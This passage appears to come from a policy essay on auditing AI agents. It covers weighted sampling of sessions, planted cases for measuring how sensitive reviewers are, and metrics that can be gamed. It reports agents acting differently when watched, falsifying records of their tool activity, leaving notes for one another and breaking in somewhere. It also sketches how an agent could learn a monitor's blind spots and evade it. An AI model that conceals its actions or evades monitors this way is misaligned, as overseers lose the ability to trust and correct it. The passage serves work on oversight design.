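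*Identity Management for Agentic AI* later added dual credentials, and *Who Owns This Agent?* added a phrase-planting method for agents that carry no identifier. Neither shows whether an action caused harm, so companies would still have to agree on who reports outcomes to whom.

Nobody can review every session closely, so reviewers should read more of the high-stakes ones and correct for it afterwards. Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions that touch live systems and 990,000 that do not, and can review 2,000. A simple random sample would include about 20 of the live ones. If the company instead reviews 1,000 from each group, every live session stands for ten and every other session for 990. Five failures among the live sessions and one among the others then give

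**5 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 1,040 failures in a million sessions**

Without the weights, six failures in 2,000 sessions would give an estimate of 3,000 in a million. The weighted estimate is much better for live systems, but it depends largely on one failure in the other group. The company must also record each session's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because it cannot reliably reconstruct the weights later.

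These estimates require the reviewers' sensitivity, which the company can measure by planting cases. The planted cases should be harmless but realistic, arrive at unpredictable times and cover many kinds of failure. The company should keep the list of them hidden from both agents and reviewers, and exclude them from its incident counts. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted failures and find 40 real ones, the best estimate of the real total is 50, if real failures are no harder to spot than planted ones.

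Li and colleagues found a link between braking and crashes in data protected by differential privacy, and companies could use the same protection to publish data on refused requests and hours of access. Reports of near-disasters at individual companies would need something like the trusted intermediary that aviation uses.

### Hidden, gamed and unprecedented failures

Agents may behave differently when they know someone is watching. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all conventional tests as tests, and METR found agents falsifying some of their recorded tool activity. Companies can keep logs where agents cannot edit them and compare those logs with the affected systems' own records. Planted cases are a less reliable test of a monitor when agents conceal their actions deliberately than when they make honest mistakes. If a monitor catches 95% of planted cases, an agent that can learn what the other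 5% have in common may evade it every time, so the monitor would probably catch less than 95% of deliberate concealment.

People also adapt to published targets. TapRooT, a company that sells methods for investigating accidents, tells of a supervisor who began carrying a first-aid kit to keep injured workers away from the site nurse. Recorded first-aid cases fell sharply, but the site was no safer. A company judged on how often its agents attempt actions outside their authority could similarly stop logging the attempts that were refused. Outside evaluators could make this harder by choosing the planted cases themselves and checking whether they appear in the company's figures. Protection from punishment, as in flight data monitoring, reduces the incentive to hide events but also weakens the pressure to prevent them.

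A new kind of failure may have no recorded precursor. To allow for surprises, reviewers in the nuclear programme flag any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage, even if it meets none of the other criteria. Reviewers have much less experience with agents, and the agents keep changing. OpenAI's agents left their first notes for one another about two months before the Hugging Face break-in. A more capable agent might go from a first workaround to a break-in within a single session, so the precursor and the disaster would appear in the log together.
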